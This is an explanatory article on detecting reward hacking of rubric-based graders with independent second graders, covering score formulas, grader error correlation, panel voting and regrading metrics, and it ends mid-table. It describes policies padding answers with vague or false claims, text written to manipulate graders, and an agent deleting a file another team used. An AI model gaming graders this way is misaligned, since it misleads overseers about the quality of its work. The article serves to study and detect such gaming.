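# Detecting reward hacking of rubric-based grading with independent graders

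## What it means to game a rubric

Rubric-based grading scores an AI system's work against a written list of criteria. A language model checks whether the work meets each criterion, and a short calculation combines the results into a single score. Developers use these scores to train and compare AI systems. A system trained to raise its score can learn to gain points without improving its answers, or while making them worse, which researchers call reward hacking. One way to expose it is to have the same work judged again by a grader that played no part in producing the original score.

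Rubrics are attractive because many useful tasks, such as giving medical advice or explaining a research area, have no answer key. A program can check the final result of a mathematics problem or run tests on code, but nothing comparable exists for these tasks. A rubric breaks the vague question of whether an answer is good into smaller yes-or-no questions that people can read and dispute.

### From criteria to a score

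A rubric is a list of criteria, each weighted by how much it matters. The grader receives the question, the answer and the criteria, and returns a 1 or a 0 for each criterion. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge a whole rubric in one call. One of their test sets was HealthBench-Hard, which has 1,000 medical prompts with rubrics written by physicians.

Most criteria describe something desirable and have a positive weight. Others describe a fault and have a negative weight. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, combine the two kinds as follows:

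$$R=\frac{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k\,g_k+\sum_{k:\,w_k<0}|w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the grader judges that the criterion holds and 0 otherwise. The numerator adds the weight of each desirable feature that is present and the absolute value of the weight of each fault that is absent. The denominator is the largest possible total, so the score lies between 0 and 1. If every weight is positive, the second sum is zero and the score is points earned divided by points available, which is the formula Yang and colleagues use.

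Suppose someone asks how to remove a tick from their skin, and the rubric for that question has four criteria (the example is invented).

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Tells the reader to grip the tick close to the skin with fine-tipped tweezers and pull it straight up | +4 |
| Tells the reader to watch for both a rash and a fever over the following weeks | +3 |
| Names a disease that ticks can pass on | +1 |
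| Recommends burning or smothering the tick | −2 |

A short answer correctly explains how to use the tweezers and tells the reader to wash the bite. It earns 4 points for the tweezers, 2 for not recommending fire or petroleum jelly, and none for the rash and fever or the disease, so it gets 6 points out of 10, a score of 0.6. A blank page would score 0.2 because it doesn't recommend fire or petroleum jelly either.

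The weights also determine how much a grading mistake changes the score. A wrong verdict on the rash and fever changes it by 0.3, and a wrong verdict on the disease changes it by only 0.1.

### Where the scores steer a system

Rubric scores have their strongest influence in reinforcement learning, training in which a model produces answers, receives a score for each, and shifts toward the kinds of answers that scored well. The model in training is the policy, and the grader whose score the policy is optimized for is the first grader. Both research groups above used Group Relative Policy Optimization. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of answers (16 in the experiments of Yang and colleagues), and the first grader scores them. The training program subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. It then adjusts the policy so that answers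 above the average become more likely and answers below it less likely.

In Mahmoud and colleagues' training runs, the policy received only the question, not the rubric, so anything it learned about the criteria came from the scores.

Benchmark evaluation creates a weaker form of the same pressure. The model doesn't change during the test, but a developer who tries ten versions and keeps the highest-scoring one has selected for whatever the grader rewards.

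An agent can also draft a report, receive from a grader the criteria that the draft failed, and revise until the draft passes. In a variant, a program rewrites the agent's standing instructions and keeps the wording that yields the best score. Neither process changes the model's parameters, but the work still shifts towards what the grader accepts. This may happen quickly, because an agent that can read the criteria can tailor its work to their wording.

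### Two routes to unearned points

Most scores used to train AI systems are proxies for something harder to measure. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) gives two examples: user ratings stand in for helpful conversation, and unit tests stand in for working code. He defines reward hacking as pursuing an unexpected and undesirable strategy that scores highly but is not the intended behaviour. Such a strategy can succeed against a rubric in two ways.

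Grader failure is gaming that works because the first grader misapplies the rubric. A rubric gap is the omission of something that matters from the rubric, which allows gaming even when the grader applies the rubric correctly. Mahmoud and colleagues draw this distinction, using the terms "verifier failure" and "rubric-design limitations".

As an example of grader failure, suppose the policy adds one sentence to the tick answer: "Stay attentive to your health in the weeks that follow." The criterion requires the answer to mention a rash and a fever, and this sentence mentions neither. A careless grader sees that the sentence is about aftercare and marks the criterion as met. This raises the score from 0.6 to 0.9, although the reader has learned nothing about what to look for. Mahmoud and colleagues call it "topical alignment" when a grader checks the general subject instead of the precise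 claim. Graders also make mistakes on criteria with several parts, giving full credit to an answer that covers only one.

Training then amplifies the mistake. In a group of four answers, three plain versions might score 0.6 and one with the vague sentence 0.9. The average is 0.675 and the standard deviation about 0.13, so the plain answers get normalized scores of roughly −0.58 and the padded one gets +1.73. The update makes the padding more likely because of one mistaken verdict.

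If similar criteria recur across many prompts, a policy can use the same trick to score well on all of them. Yang and colleagues point to generic items such as "well-organized", which a policy can satisfy by opening every answer with a bulleted summary, regardless of what follows.

Suppose the policy adds a second sentence: "Ticks can carry Lyme disease, a viral infection that antibiotics cannot treat." The sentence correctly names a disease that ticks can pass on, so a careful grader ought to award the point. But Lyme disease is bacterial and antibiotics do treat it. A reader who believed the sentence might put off seeing a doctor. No criterion covers the truth of added claims, so the error doesn't lower the score, and the answer gets 1.0.

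| Answer | First grader's score | Score under a correct reading of the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Tweezers and washing only | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| With the vague sentence about health | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| With the false sentence about Lyme disease as well | 1.0 | 0.7 |

A more careful grader would remove 0.3 from the final score but leave the remaining 0.1 gain, because the answer meets the rubric as written. The misleading answer would therefore still beat the plain one. Only changing the rubric, or judging the answers without it, can address that remaining gain. The example is invented but plausible, since Mahmoud and colleagues report that a policy trained with a strong grader gained in completeness while declining in factual correctness.

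The two routes can be hard to tell apart. If a criterion reads only "well-organized" and a grader accepts a muddled answer with a bulleted summary at the top, the fault could lie with the grader for reading shallowly or with the rubric's author for writing a criterion that invites shallow reading. The distinction is still useful because it helps a developer decide whether to start by replacing the grader or rewriting the rubric.

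### A result, not a motive

Gaming begins when training, selection or revision favours answers that benefit from errors by the policy or the grader, so that those errors become more common and the score rises because of them. A single error is not gaming by itself. A policy that describes Lyme disease as viral may simply have the fact wrong, and a grader that misreads one sentence has made an ordinary mistake.

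A model can game a rubric without planning to. NIST, the United States standards agency, describes reward hacking in reinforcement learning as convergence on unintended solutions that provide a high reward, and this description does not depend on what the model intends. Even a policy that has never seen the rubric can learn habits that exploit the grader.

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a research organization that tests AI models, describes AI agents that exploited bugs in scoring code or subverted the set-up of a task. METR did not attribute this to misunderstanding, because the models showed awareness that their behaviour went against users' intentions and disavowed cheating when asked. A disputed rubric point does not provide this kind of evidence from a model's conduct and statements. It may show that an answer did not deserve its credit, but not why the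 policy wrote the answer.

Recent tests of agents suggest that reward hacking in the broad sense is rare in some current models and routine in others. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the AI security company launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. It covers 20 models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 0.8%. At the other extreme, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which relays a report by TechCrunch. (In its launch announcement Gray Swan (2026) put the lowest rate at 0.7%.)

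Small differences between models in these results mean little. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports a rate of 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. A difference as large as that between 0.8% and 62.8% is meaningful. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it says it pays for the public ones itself and controls what it publishes.

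The figures are not specific to rubrics. Faisal says the test counts tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one run, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software builds and deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. A model's rate on such tasks is a poor guide to how often it would get undeserved credit from a rubric, because a model that never tampers with anything could still pad its answers.

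### Why the first score cannot reveal the problem

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers use it as a means of control. Goodhart's law is now usually stated more bluntly: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. In 2022 Leo Gao and colleagues measured the effect for learned reward models, which are trained on examples of what people prefer and then used to score answers. According to Yang and colleagues' summary of that work, quality by an independent "gold" measure rises at first with optimization, then peaks and falls.

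The early rise makes the problem hard to notice. A policy that starts out poor can gain points by giving better answers, for example by learning to mention the tweezers, and at that stage the score and the quality of the answers improve together. Later, when few real improvements are left, padding may be the easiest way to raise the score. The score doesn't show this change, because points that the first grader awards by mistake count the same as points that the answer deserves. In the tick example, a developer who looks only at the first grader's scores sees 0.6, then 0.9, then 1.0. In the runs that Yang and colleagues tracked, the first grader's score kept rising after a stronger grader's score had begun to fall.

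Grading the answers again with the same grader is unlikely to help much, because the grader will tend to repeat its mistakes, and the policy has had a whole training run to settle on answers that benefit from them.

A second grader's verdicts are used only to check the first grader, not to train the policy. Training therefore puts no direct pressure on the policy to fit the second grader's particular errors. The first grader's score is the proxy score, and the second grader's score for the same answers is the reference score, which some papers call the gold score. For the final tick answer, a careful second grader would give 0.7 where the first gave 1.0, and comparing their verdicts on each criterion would show that the difference comes from the vague sentence about health. That sentence received false credit, meaning that the first grader marked a criterion as met and the second marked it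 as unmet.

Even if the second grader is better, developers have two reasons not to train against it. The first is cost. The stronger grader that Yang and colleagues chose costs 20 times as much as their first grader, so they used it only on test answers at every twentieth training step. The second reason is more basic. Once the better grader is used for training, the policy starts to adapt to its errors, and the developer again needs another independent grader to check the results.

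A second grader can also be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel of three strong models from different families, but still treat its verdicts as a better reference, not as ground truth. How much a second grader helps depends largely on whether it makes different mistakes from the first. If it also tends to accept on-topic filler, it would accept the sentence about staying attentive to one's health, and both scores would be 1.0.

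## Choosing a second grader that is independent

A second grader exposes false credit only if it rejects what the first grader wrongly accepted. Using a different model makes this more likely but doesn't guarantee it, because two models may have been trained on the same data, be given the same instructions, or wrongly give credit for the same sentence. A grader can be independent in some of these ways but not others.

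### Five kinds of independence

| Property of the second grader | What it protects against | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Its verdicts stay out of training and selection | Answers that fit the second grader's own mistakes | The developer can't use a better grader to improve the policy |
| It comes from another model family | Mistakes that related models share | A second supplier, and disagreements that have nothing to do with gaming |
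| It doesn't see the first verdict or the reasons for it | Deference to the first grader | It may overlook evidence that the first grader found |
| It doesn't see the rubric | Rubric gaps | No verdict on individual criteria, and more room for the grader's own tastes |
| The agent can't influence it | Tampering, and work tailored to the grader's feedback | Engineering effort, and less feedback for the agent |

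The second grader's verdicts can influence which policy is released even if they are never used in training. A developer who saves the policy at intervals and releases the version that the second grader scores highest also favors versions that benefit from that grader's mistakes.

*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a measure losing value once a model trains on it, although the example involves new rubrics rather than a new grader. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B to write missing sections of academic papers, and between rounds of training they produced new rubrics aimed at the remaining faults. A score of 10 means a section does as well as the human-written original. After one round, the model scored 11.0 on the rubrics it had trained on but 7.0 on the second set, where the untrained model had scored 10.4. Part of that drop is expected because they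 designed the second set to expose the trained model's weaknesses. They kept a third set out of training, and the finished model scored 9.6 on it, compared with 11.3 and 10.4 on the two earlier sets.

Models from one developer often share training data and methods, so a grader from another developer is more likely to have different blind spots. Graders also disagree for harmless reasons, such as how strictly they read a criterion. A panel of second graders may still include a model from the first grader's developer. Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B, both from OpenAI, as first graders, and their three-member panel also includes one OpenAI model.

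A second grader that sees the first grader's verdict and explanation has been given an argument for agreeing. For the vague sentence about health in the tick example, the explanation might be "covers aftercare", which is true but irrelevant. Without that explanation, the second grader has to look for the rash and the fever itself. In a long report, though, it may miss a passage that the first grader found. The disagreement then looks like false credit from the first grader until someone compares the two explanations.

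Hiding the first verdict doesn't help if the graders' instructions contain the same flaw. Mahmoud and colleagues gave the first grader and every panel member an identical grading prompt. This helps because any difference in verdicts then comes from the models, not the wording. But the prompt also tells every grader that when a criterion lists examples after "such as", an answer needs only one of them. If whoever wrote a criterion wanted all the examples, the first grader and the panel would both give credit too easily, and comparing their verdicts would not reveal the error.

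A grader that isn't given the rubric can mark down the false claim about Lyme disease, which no criterion covers. But it can't show which criterion went wrong, and its preferences about length and style influence the result more.

Agents can also act on whatever they learn about the check. Li and colleagues addressed this problem in a system where an AI agent creates benchmarks. The agent revised each benchmark over ten rounds to make it harder for two solver models, so it could have succeeded by exploiting the quirks of those two. The researchers therefore had other models attempt the tasks and never showed the agent their results. On the selected version of one benchmark, for which a human had given detailed directions, Muse Spark 1.1, one of the two solvers, scored 43.5 out of 100. Nemotron, an outside model, scored 39.1, so the benchmark was not hard only for the two solvers. The rest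 of the system was less independent, because Muse Spark 1.1 also built the benchmark, graded the answers and judged the benchmark's quality.

The work itself is the one source of influence that isolation can't remove. A grader has to read an answer to judge it, and the answer may contain text that serves only to sway the grader.

### Strength is a separate property

The second grader also has to be good at applying the rubric. A coin toss is independent of the first grader in all of these ways, but it is useless as a check.

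Mahmoud and colleagues compared several candidates before choosing their first graders. The candidates graded answers that a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, gave to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts. The researchers checked each verdict against the majority vote of their panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. A false positive is a criterion that the candidate accepted and the panel rejected, and a false negative is the reverse.

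| Grader | Agreement, medicine | Agreement, science | False positives, medicine | False positives, science | False negatives, medicine | False negatives, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 93.0% | 4.4% | 4.1% | 3.0% | 2.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 92.1% | 4.8% | 5.5% | 3.2% | 2.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4% | 90.8% | 5.0% | 5.7% | 4.5% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 75.8% | 10.3% | 19.8% | 6.8% | 4.4% |
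| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 67.5% | 37.1% | 31.0% | 1.0% | 1.5% |

For each subject the three figures add up to 100, apart from rounding, so the errors are shares of all verdicts. The share wrongly accepted must be higher among only the criteria that the panel rejected. Suppose the panel rejected 60 of every 100 medical criteria (an invented figure). Qwen3-30B-A3B would then have accepted about 37 of those 60, so as a second grader it would let most false credit through. GPT-5 would have accepted four or five.

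The results also vary by subject. GPT-4o-mini produced almost twice as many false positives in science as in medicine, so a developer can't assume that a grader tested in one field will do as well in another. Size is an imperfect guide to a grader's performance, since GPT-OSS-20B came within two percentage points of the larger GPT-OSS-120B in both subjects. Mahmoud and colleagues chose GPT-4o-mini as their weak first grader and GPT-OSS-120B as their strong one. They note that the stronger model costs much more to run, which is partly why developers often train with weak graders.

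These figures are for answers that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote before it was trained on the rubric scores. A grader may do worse on answers from a policy that has adapted to a similar grader over a whole training run.

Li and colleagues found that a weak grader also had trouble with some kinds of writing. They tuned rubrics so that expert human text would score higher than a model's text, then had four graders apply them. On stories and Wikipedia sections, the weak grader, Qwen3.5-27B, scored the model's text higher on average, by 0.55 and 0.39 points respectively, while the other three favoured the human text. On academic papers, all four favoured the human text by similar amounts.

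The tuned rubrics also worked with a second strong grader. Li and colleagues tuned the rubrics for paper sections with Muse Spark 1.1 as the grader. On papers held back from the tuning, Muse Spark 1.1 scored the human text 1.35 points above the model's, and GPT-5.6, from another company, scored it 1.79 points above. A developer who replaces one strong grader with another may therefore be able to keep the rubric, at least for this task.

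Muse Spark 1.1 had also written the model's text, so the smaller gap could reflect a bias towards its own writing. The evidence for this is weak, because the gaps were almost equal, at 2.51 and 2.49, with a second version of the rubrics that drew on the human text.

### What shared errors cost

Suppose two graders each wrongly accept 10% of the criteria that answers fail to meet. If their errors are independent, both wrongly accept the same criterion 1% of the time. If their errors are correlated, the figure is higher:

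$$P(\text{both wrong})=p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two error rates, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors, which is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when the graders always err together. With both error rates at 0.1 and a correlation of 0.5, the probability that both graders err is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5%.

A second grader is useful for detection to the extent that it catches the first grader's mistakes. Suppose the first grader wrongly accepts 10 out of 100 unmet criteria. An independent second grader with a 10% error rate rejects nine of those 10 on average. The correlated grader has the same overall error rate but rejects only 4.5 on average, because it errs on 55% of the criteria that the first grader wrongly accepted.

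The second grader fails on 55% of the answers that the first grader wrongly accepts. This rate matters more as training continues, because the policy shifts towards those answers. A test on ordinary answers, where the second grader fails only 10% of the time, would make it look much safer than it is.

The formula also shows when a weaker grader may be the better choice. Suppose a strong second grader wrongly accepts only 5% of unmet criteria, but its errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the first grader's. It will accept about 3.8 of the first grader's 10 mistakes. A weaker grader with an error rate of 20% and no correlation will accept two. However, the weaker grader may also reject more criteria that answers do meet, and someone has to sort out these false alarms.

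### Panels and voting rules

A panel reduces dependence on any one grader but requires several calls to expensive models for each answer. The developer also has to choose a rule for combining the verdicts. Flagging a credit when any member rejects it misses little gaming but raises many false alarms. Requiring every member to reject it makes false alarms rare but misses more gaming.

The table below shows this for a panel of three. Each member wrongly accepts 10% of unmet criteria and wrongly rejects 10% of met ones. In the correlated case, the three members give one shared verdict on a random half of the criteria and judge the other half independently, so the correlation between any two members is 0.5.

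| Rule for flagging a credit | Gaming missed, independent errors | False alarms, independent errors | Gaming missed, correlated errors | False alarms, correlated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single grader rejects it | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| At least one of three rejects it | 0.1% | 27.1% | 5.1% | 18.6% |
| At least two of three reject it | 2.8% | 2.8% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| All three reject it | 27.1% | 0.1% | 18.6% | 5.1% |

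A majority vote of three graders cuts both kinds of mistake from 10% to 2.8% when their errors are independent, but only to 6.4% when their errors are correlated. As the correlation rises, every row moves towards the figures for a single grader, because three graders that always agree give the same verdicts as one, while costing three times as much.

Mahmoud and colleagues used the majority vote to compare candidate graders but required unanimity for the reference score and for the exploitation rate, their measure of gaming. A credit counts as incorrect in that measure only if all three members reject it. They consider unanimity a conservative rule, so they describe the resulting rates as lower bounds.

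That reasoning depends on how independent the panel members are. Suppose the first grader has credited 100 criteria, 10 of which the answers don't deserve. With the independent errors in the table, a unanimous panel flags about seven credits, which is fewer than the 10 undeserved ones. With the correlated errors, it flags almost 13, because it flags between four and five deserved credits along with about eight undeserved ones.

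A rule that requires all three panel members to reject a criterion also gives the most lenient member a veto. When the researchers compared each member with the other two, agreement was between 95% and 97%, but some members were more lenient than others. On 3.8% of criteria in medicine, Gemini 3 Pro accepted what the other two rejected, and on 0.9% it rejected what they accepted. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 1.0% and 3.5%. The unanimous rule will miss any false credit that Gemini 3 Pro accepts, as well as any that GPT-5.4 accepts because it shares a blind spot with a first grader from the same company.

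### How often models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, Helm and HuggingFace's. The Helm data covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong options. In the HuggingFace data, which covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing. Some wrong options are more plausible than others, so even unrelated models may converge on them. Whatever the cause, shared errors make a second model less likely to catch the first one's mistakes.

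Pairing models from different companies gave only partial protection against shared errors. On Helm, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers 2.2 percentage points more often than comparable pairs from different companies, while an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy was associated with a rise of about 5.5 points. On HuggingFace, a shared company was associated with a rise of 6.6 points, a shared base architecture with 7.6 and the same increase in accuracy with 1.4. One pair on Helm, a model from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

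These percentages are not the correlation in the formula above. They record which wrong answer two models chose after both had erred, not how often both erred. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure that comes closer. It starts from the fact that accurate models agree often simply because both are right, and it subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

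$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected of two independent models with the same accuracies. Two graders that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of yes-or-no verdicts if they were independent, because both would be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. If they agree on 91% instead, the result is (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. For yes-or-no verdicts and equal error rates, this equals the correlation $\rho$ used earlier. Goel and colleagues' full measure also uses the probability each model gives to each option.

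The same arithmetic shows why high agreement within a panel doesn't prove that the panel is accurate. Two graders that are each right 97.5% of the time, with unrelated errors, agree on about 95% of criteria. Two graders that are each right only 90% of the time also agree on about 95% if their errors have a correlation of about 0.72. Only labels from outside the panel, such as human experts' verdicts, can distinguish these cases.

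Goel and colleagues then tested whether graders favour models that resemble them. They used 8,707 difficult questions that models could answer either by choosing an option or in their own words. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each of nine graders. The graders then judged the free-text answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, compared with 67% of answers from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, however, Llama-3.1-70B had scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B 41%.

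The pattern also held between models of different families. Every grader tended to give higher scores to models more similar to itself, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy. The remaining correlation between score and similarity ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 and tended to be lower for larger graders. The common precaution of excluding a grader's own answers from a leaderboard therefore leaves much of this favouritism in place.

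Kim and colleagues show how such favouritism can arise without any preference for a familiar style. They used leading models' answers as the key for marking other models. When a model made the same mistake as the marker, the mistake counted as correct. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the marker, especially those from the same provider. More accurate models lost points wherever they were right and the marker was wrong.

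Training data can link models from different companies, because developers often fine-tune one model on answers written by another. *Preference Leakage* (2025) compares such student models on the benchmarks Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0, using the models that wrote the training answers as graders. In most of the pairs tested, graders favoured their own students. The bias was stronger for smaller students, possibly because small models mainly learn features that recur throughout the data, such as its format. A developer should therefore check which model wrote the policy's training data as well as which company made the second grader.

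Some errors may be common to most language models. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted the false credits from their training runs by the kind of mistake the first grader had made. GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many false credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each kind of mistake were nearly identical. They take this as a sign of a general weakness in checking rubrics. However, both graders come from OpenAI and used the same prompt, which could also explain the similarity. The analysis also covers only mistakes that the whole panel caught, so it would miss errors that the panel shared with the first grader. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out such errors.

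Li and colleagues report what may be one such shared error. Before tuning any rubrics, they had GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 compare sections of high-quality academic papers with replacements written by the same two models. Without a rubric, the graders preferred the replacement in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on which model wrote and which judged. With ordinary model-generated rubrics, they preferred it every time. The researchers assumed that the published section was better, which won't always be true. But if it usually was, two strong graders from different companies share a bias towards machine-written prose, and a panel containing both would have the same bias.

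Both large comparisons used models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models are not necessarily more diverse, since Kim et al. and Goel et al. both found that models' errors became more alike as the models became more capable.

### When the second grader is fooled as well

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested how well a separate, stronger grader detects gaming. Their second grader, gpt-oss-120b (also listed in the table of candidates), scored answers from 0 to 9. They used about 164,000 of its ratings to train smaller Qwen3 first graders with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

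The experiment used two types of first grader. Non-reasoning graders gave a score straight away. Reasoning graders wrote an analysis before scoring, which they learned to do first by imitating gpt-oss-120b's reasoning and then by reinforcement learning. Three small policies were trained against these graders for up to 1,200 steps, while gpt-oss-120b scored their answers to 1,000 separate test prompts. Those scores were not used in training.

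The check worked when the first grader was a non-reasoning model. Most policies eventually received the maximum score of 9 from the grader they trained against, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b began to fall. Using a larger first grader delayed this decline but did not prevent it.

With reasoning first graders, both scores rose. The reference score improved slowly for roughly the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then climbed quickly. A developer who saw only these two curves would have concluded that the training had succeeded.

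Liu and colleagues read about 100 outputs from one of the policies, a version of Llama-3.1-8B, and found that it consistently failed to do what the user had asked and added text aimed at the grader to make the result look acceptable. The grading prompt already included warnings against manipulation. The researchers rewrote it several times to target this strategy, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it.

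The high scores carried over to Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark that the policy had not trained on. It uses different prompts and a different grader, GPT-4.1, which compares two answers instead of scoring one. On creative writing, the Llama policy beat the benchmark's baseline model in 89.6% of comparisons, more than the far more capable Gemini 2.5, at 85.2%. On hard prompts, it won only 39.1%. Another Llama policy, which had trained against a reasoning grader that compared pairs of answers, had also learned to manipulate the grader. It scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, compared with 92.4% and 86.8% for OpenAI's o3.

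The result is limited to small policies, and only one of the three reached that level on Arena-Hard-V2. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, so the benchmark result doesn't show that the strategy would work on a grader from an unrelated developer. Newer graders may detect this strategy, but further training could lead a policy to a different one.

A further experiment suggests why the second grader, gpt-oss-120b, failed. Liu and colleagues trained some reasoning graders by reinforcement learning alone, without training them to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning. Policies trained against these graders gamed them too, but this time gpt-oss-120b gave the policies low scores. A first grader that imitates the second grader's reasoning may also acquire its weaknesses, so a policy that learns to exploit the first can exploit both. The graders trained to imitate gpt-oss-120b were also somewhat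 more accurate, which could explain part of the difference.

Ordinary accuracy tests would not have predicted these outcomes. The graders with 4 billion parameters had similar agreement with gpt-oss-120b, at 85.9 out of 100 with the imitation stage and 85.1 without it. Yet gpt-oss-120b missed the gaming that resulted from one kind of training and caught the gaming that resulted from the other. Policies also learned to game a non-reasoning grader with 14 billion parameters that used rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b, even though its agreement was 89.7, slightly above the best reasoning grader's 89.3.

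A policy can therefore be gaming the first grader even when its reference score rises, the second grader is stronger than the first, and the second grader's verdicts are not used in training. A developer can reduce this risk by choosing a second grader that was not used to teach the first and comes from a different company, and by having people read some of the answers. Reading about 100 was enough for Liu and colleagues because the policy used its strategy every time. If a trick appeared in only one answer in 100, a random sample of 100 would miss it more than a third of the time.

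## Regrading the same answers against the same rubric

The most direct use of a second grader is to have it rescore answers that the first grader has already scored, using the same rubric. Any difference between their scores must then come from the graders. This check detects grader failures but not rubric gaps, because an answer that exploits a gap does meet the criteria.

### The procedure

A developer who is training a policy can run the check in four steps:

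1. Set aside a fixed group of prompts, each with a rubric, and keep them out of training.
2. Have the policy answer all of them before training starts and again at regular intervals, and save the answers.
3. Give every saved answer to both graders, with the same instructions and the same scoring formula.
4. Plot the two total scores over time, then compare the graders' verdicts on single criteria.

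The prompts have to stay out of training partly because scores on familiar prompts can get too high to be informative. Late in training, the first grader's scores for the largest medical policy that Yang and colleagues trained averaged 98% on the training prompts, so they could barely rise further. The same grader's score reached 72% on HealthBench-Hard, which shares no prompts with the training data.

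Mahmoud and colleagues graded answers to 300 test prompts per subject every 25 training steps, and Yang and colleagues ran their check every 20 steps. A reference score can rise and then fall back close to where it began, which a single check at the end of training could miss.

Step 3 is easy to get slightly wrong. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) had their reference graders judge one criterion per call but let the first graders judge up to three at once. Some of the disagreement they measured may come from this difference in format.

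Regrading adds few calls to a training run. In the medical runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, the policy wrote 16 answers to each of 12,519 prompts in each of five passes through the data, so the first grader had about a million answers to score. Regrading 300 answers at each of 19 checkpoints with a panel of three graders takes about 17,000 calls if each call covers a whole rubric. That is less than 2% of the first grader's workload, although each call to a strong model costs far more.

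### Three measures of disagreement

The score gap is the proxy score minus the reference score, each averaged over all the test prompts at training step $t$:

$$G(t)=R^{\text{proxy}}(t)-R^{\text{ref}}(t)$$

For the final tick answer, which the first grader scored 1.0 and a careful second grader 0.7, the gap is 0.3.

A small gap can hide many mistakes, because wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancel out. Yang and colleagues therefore also count the criteria on which the graders disagree. Let $a_k$ be 1 if the first grader gives credit for criterion $k$ and 0 if not, let $b_k$ be the same for the second grader, and let $K$ be the number of criteria over all answers. The overclaim fraction $O$ and its counterpart, the underclaim fraction $U$, are:

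$$O=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}a_k\,(1-b_k),\qquad U=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(1-a_k)\,b_k$$

Subtracting the share of criteria that the second grader credits from the share that the first grader credits gives $O-U$. If the first grader wrongly accepts 20 criteria in 100 and wrongly rejects another 20, both graders credit the same share of criteria even though they disagree on 40% of the verdicts. The tick answer has one false credit among four criteria, so its overclaim fraction is 25%.

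*Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) explains that a wrong acceptance can push a policy towards work that fails the rubric, while a wrong rejection may slow learning but doesn't reward failure. Combined accuracy measures such as F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with either kind of mistake, can hide which kind a grader makes. The paper compared two graders, Archipelago and Gandalf, on agents' work that people had labelled. It could not separate them by F1, but Archipelago wrongly rejected about 45 more criteria than Gandalf each time it graded the set.

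Neither the score gap nor the overclaim fraction separates what the policy has just learned from what it did before training. Mahmoud and colleagues designed the exploitation rate for this purpose. It looks only at criteria that the first grader credits at one checkpoint and did not credit at the checkpoint before:

$$E(t)=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,N_k(t)\,J_k(t)}{\sum_k w_k\,N_k(t)}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, $N_k(t)$ is 1 if the credit is new at checkpoint $t$, and $J_k(t)$ is 1 if every member of the panel rejects the criterion. The sums run over all criteria for all test prompts.

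Suppose five criteria are newly credited, with these weights:

| Weight | Panel members who reject the criterion | Incorrect under a unanimous rule | Incorrect under a majority rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 of 3 | No | No |
| 4 | 3 of 3 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 2 of 3 | No | Yes |
| 2 | 3 of 3 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 1 of 3 | No | No |

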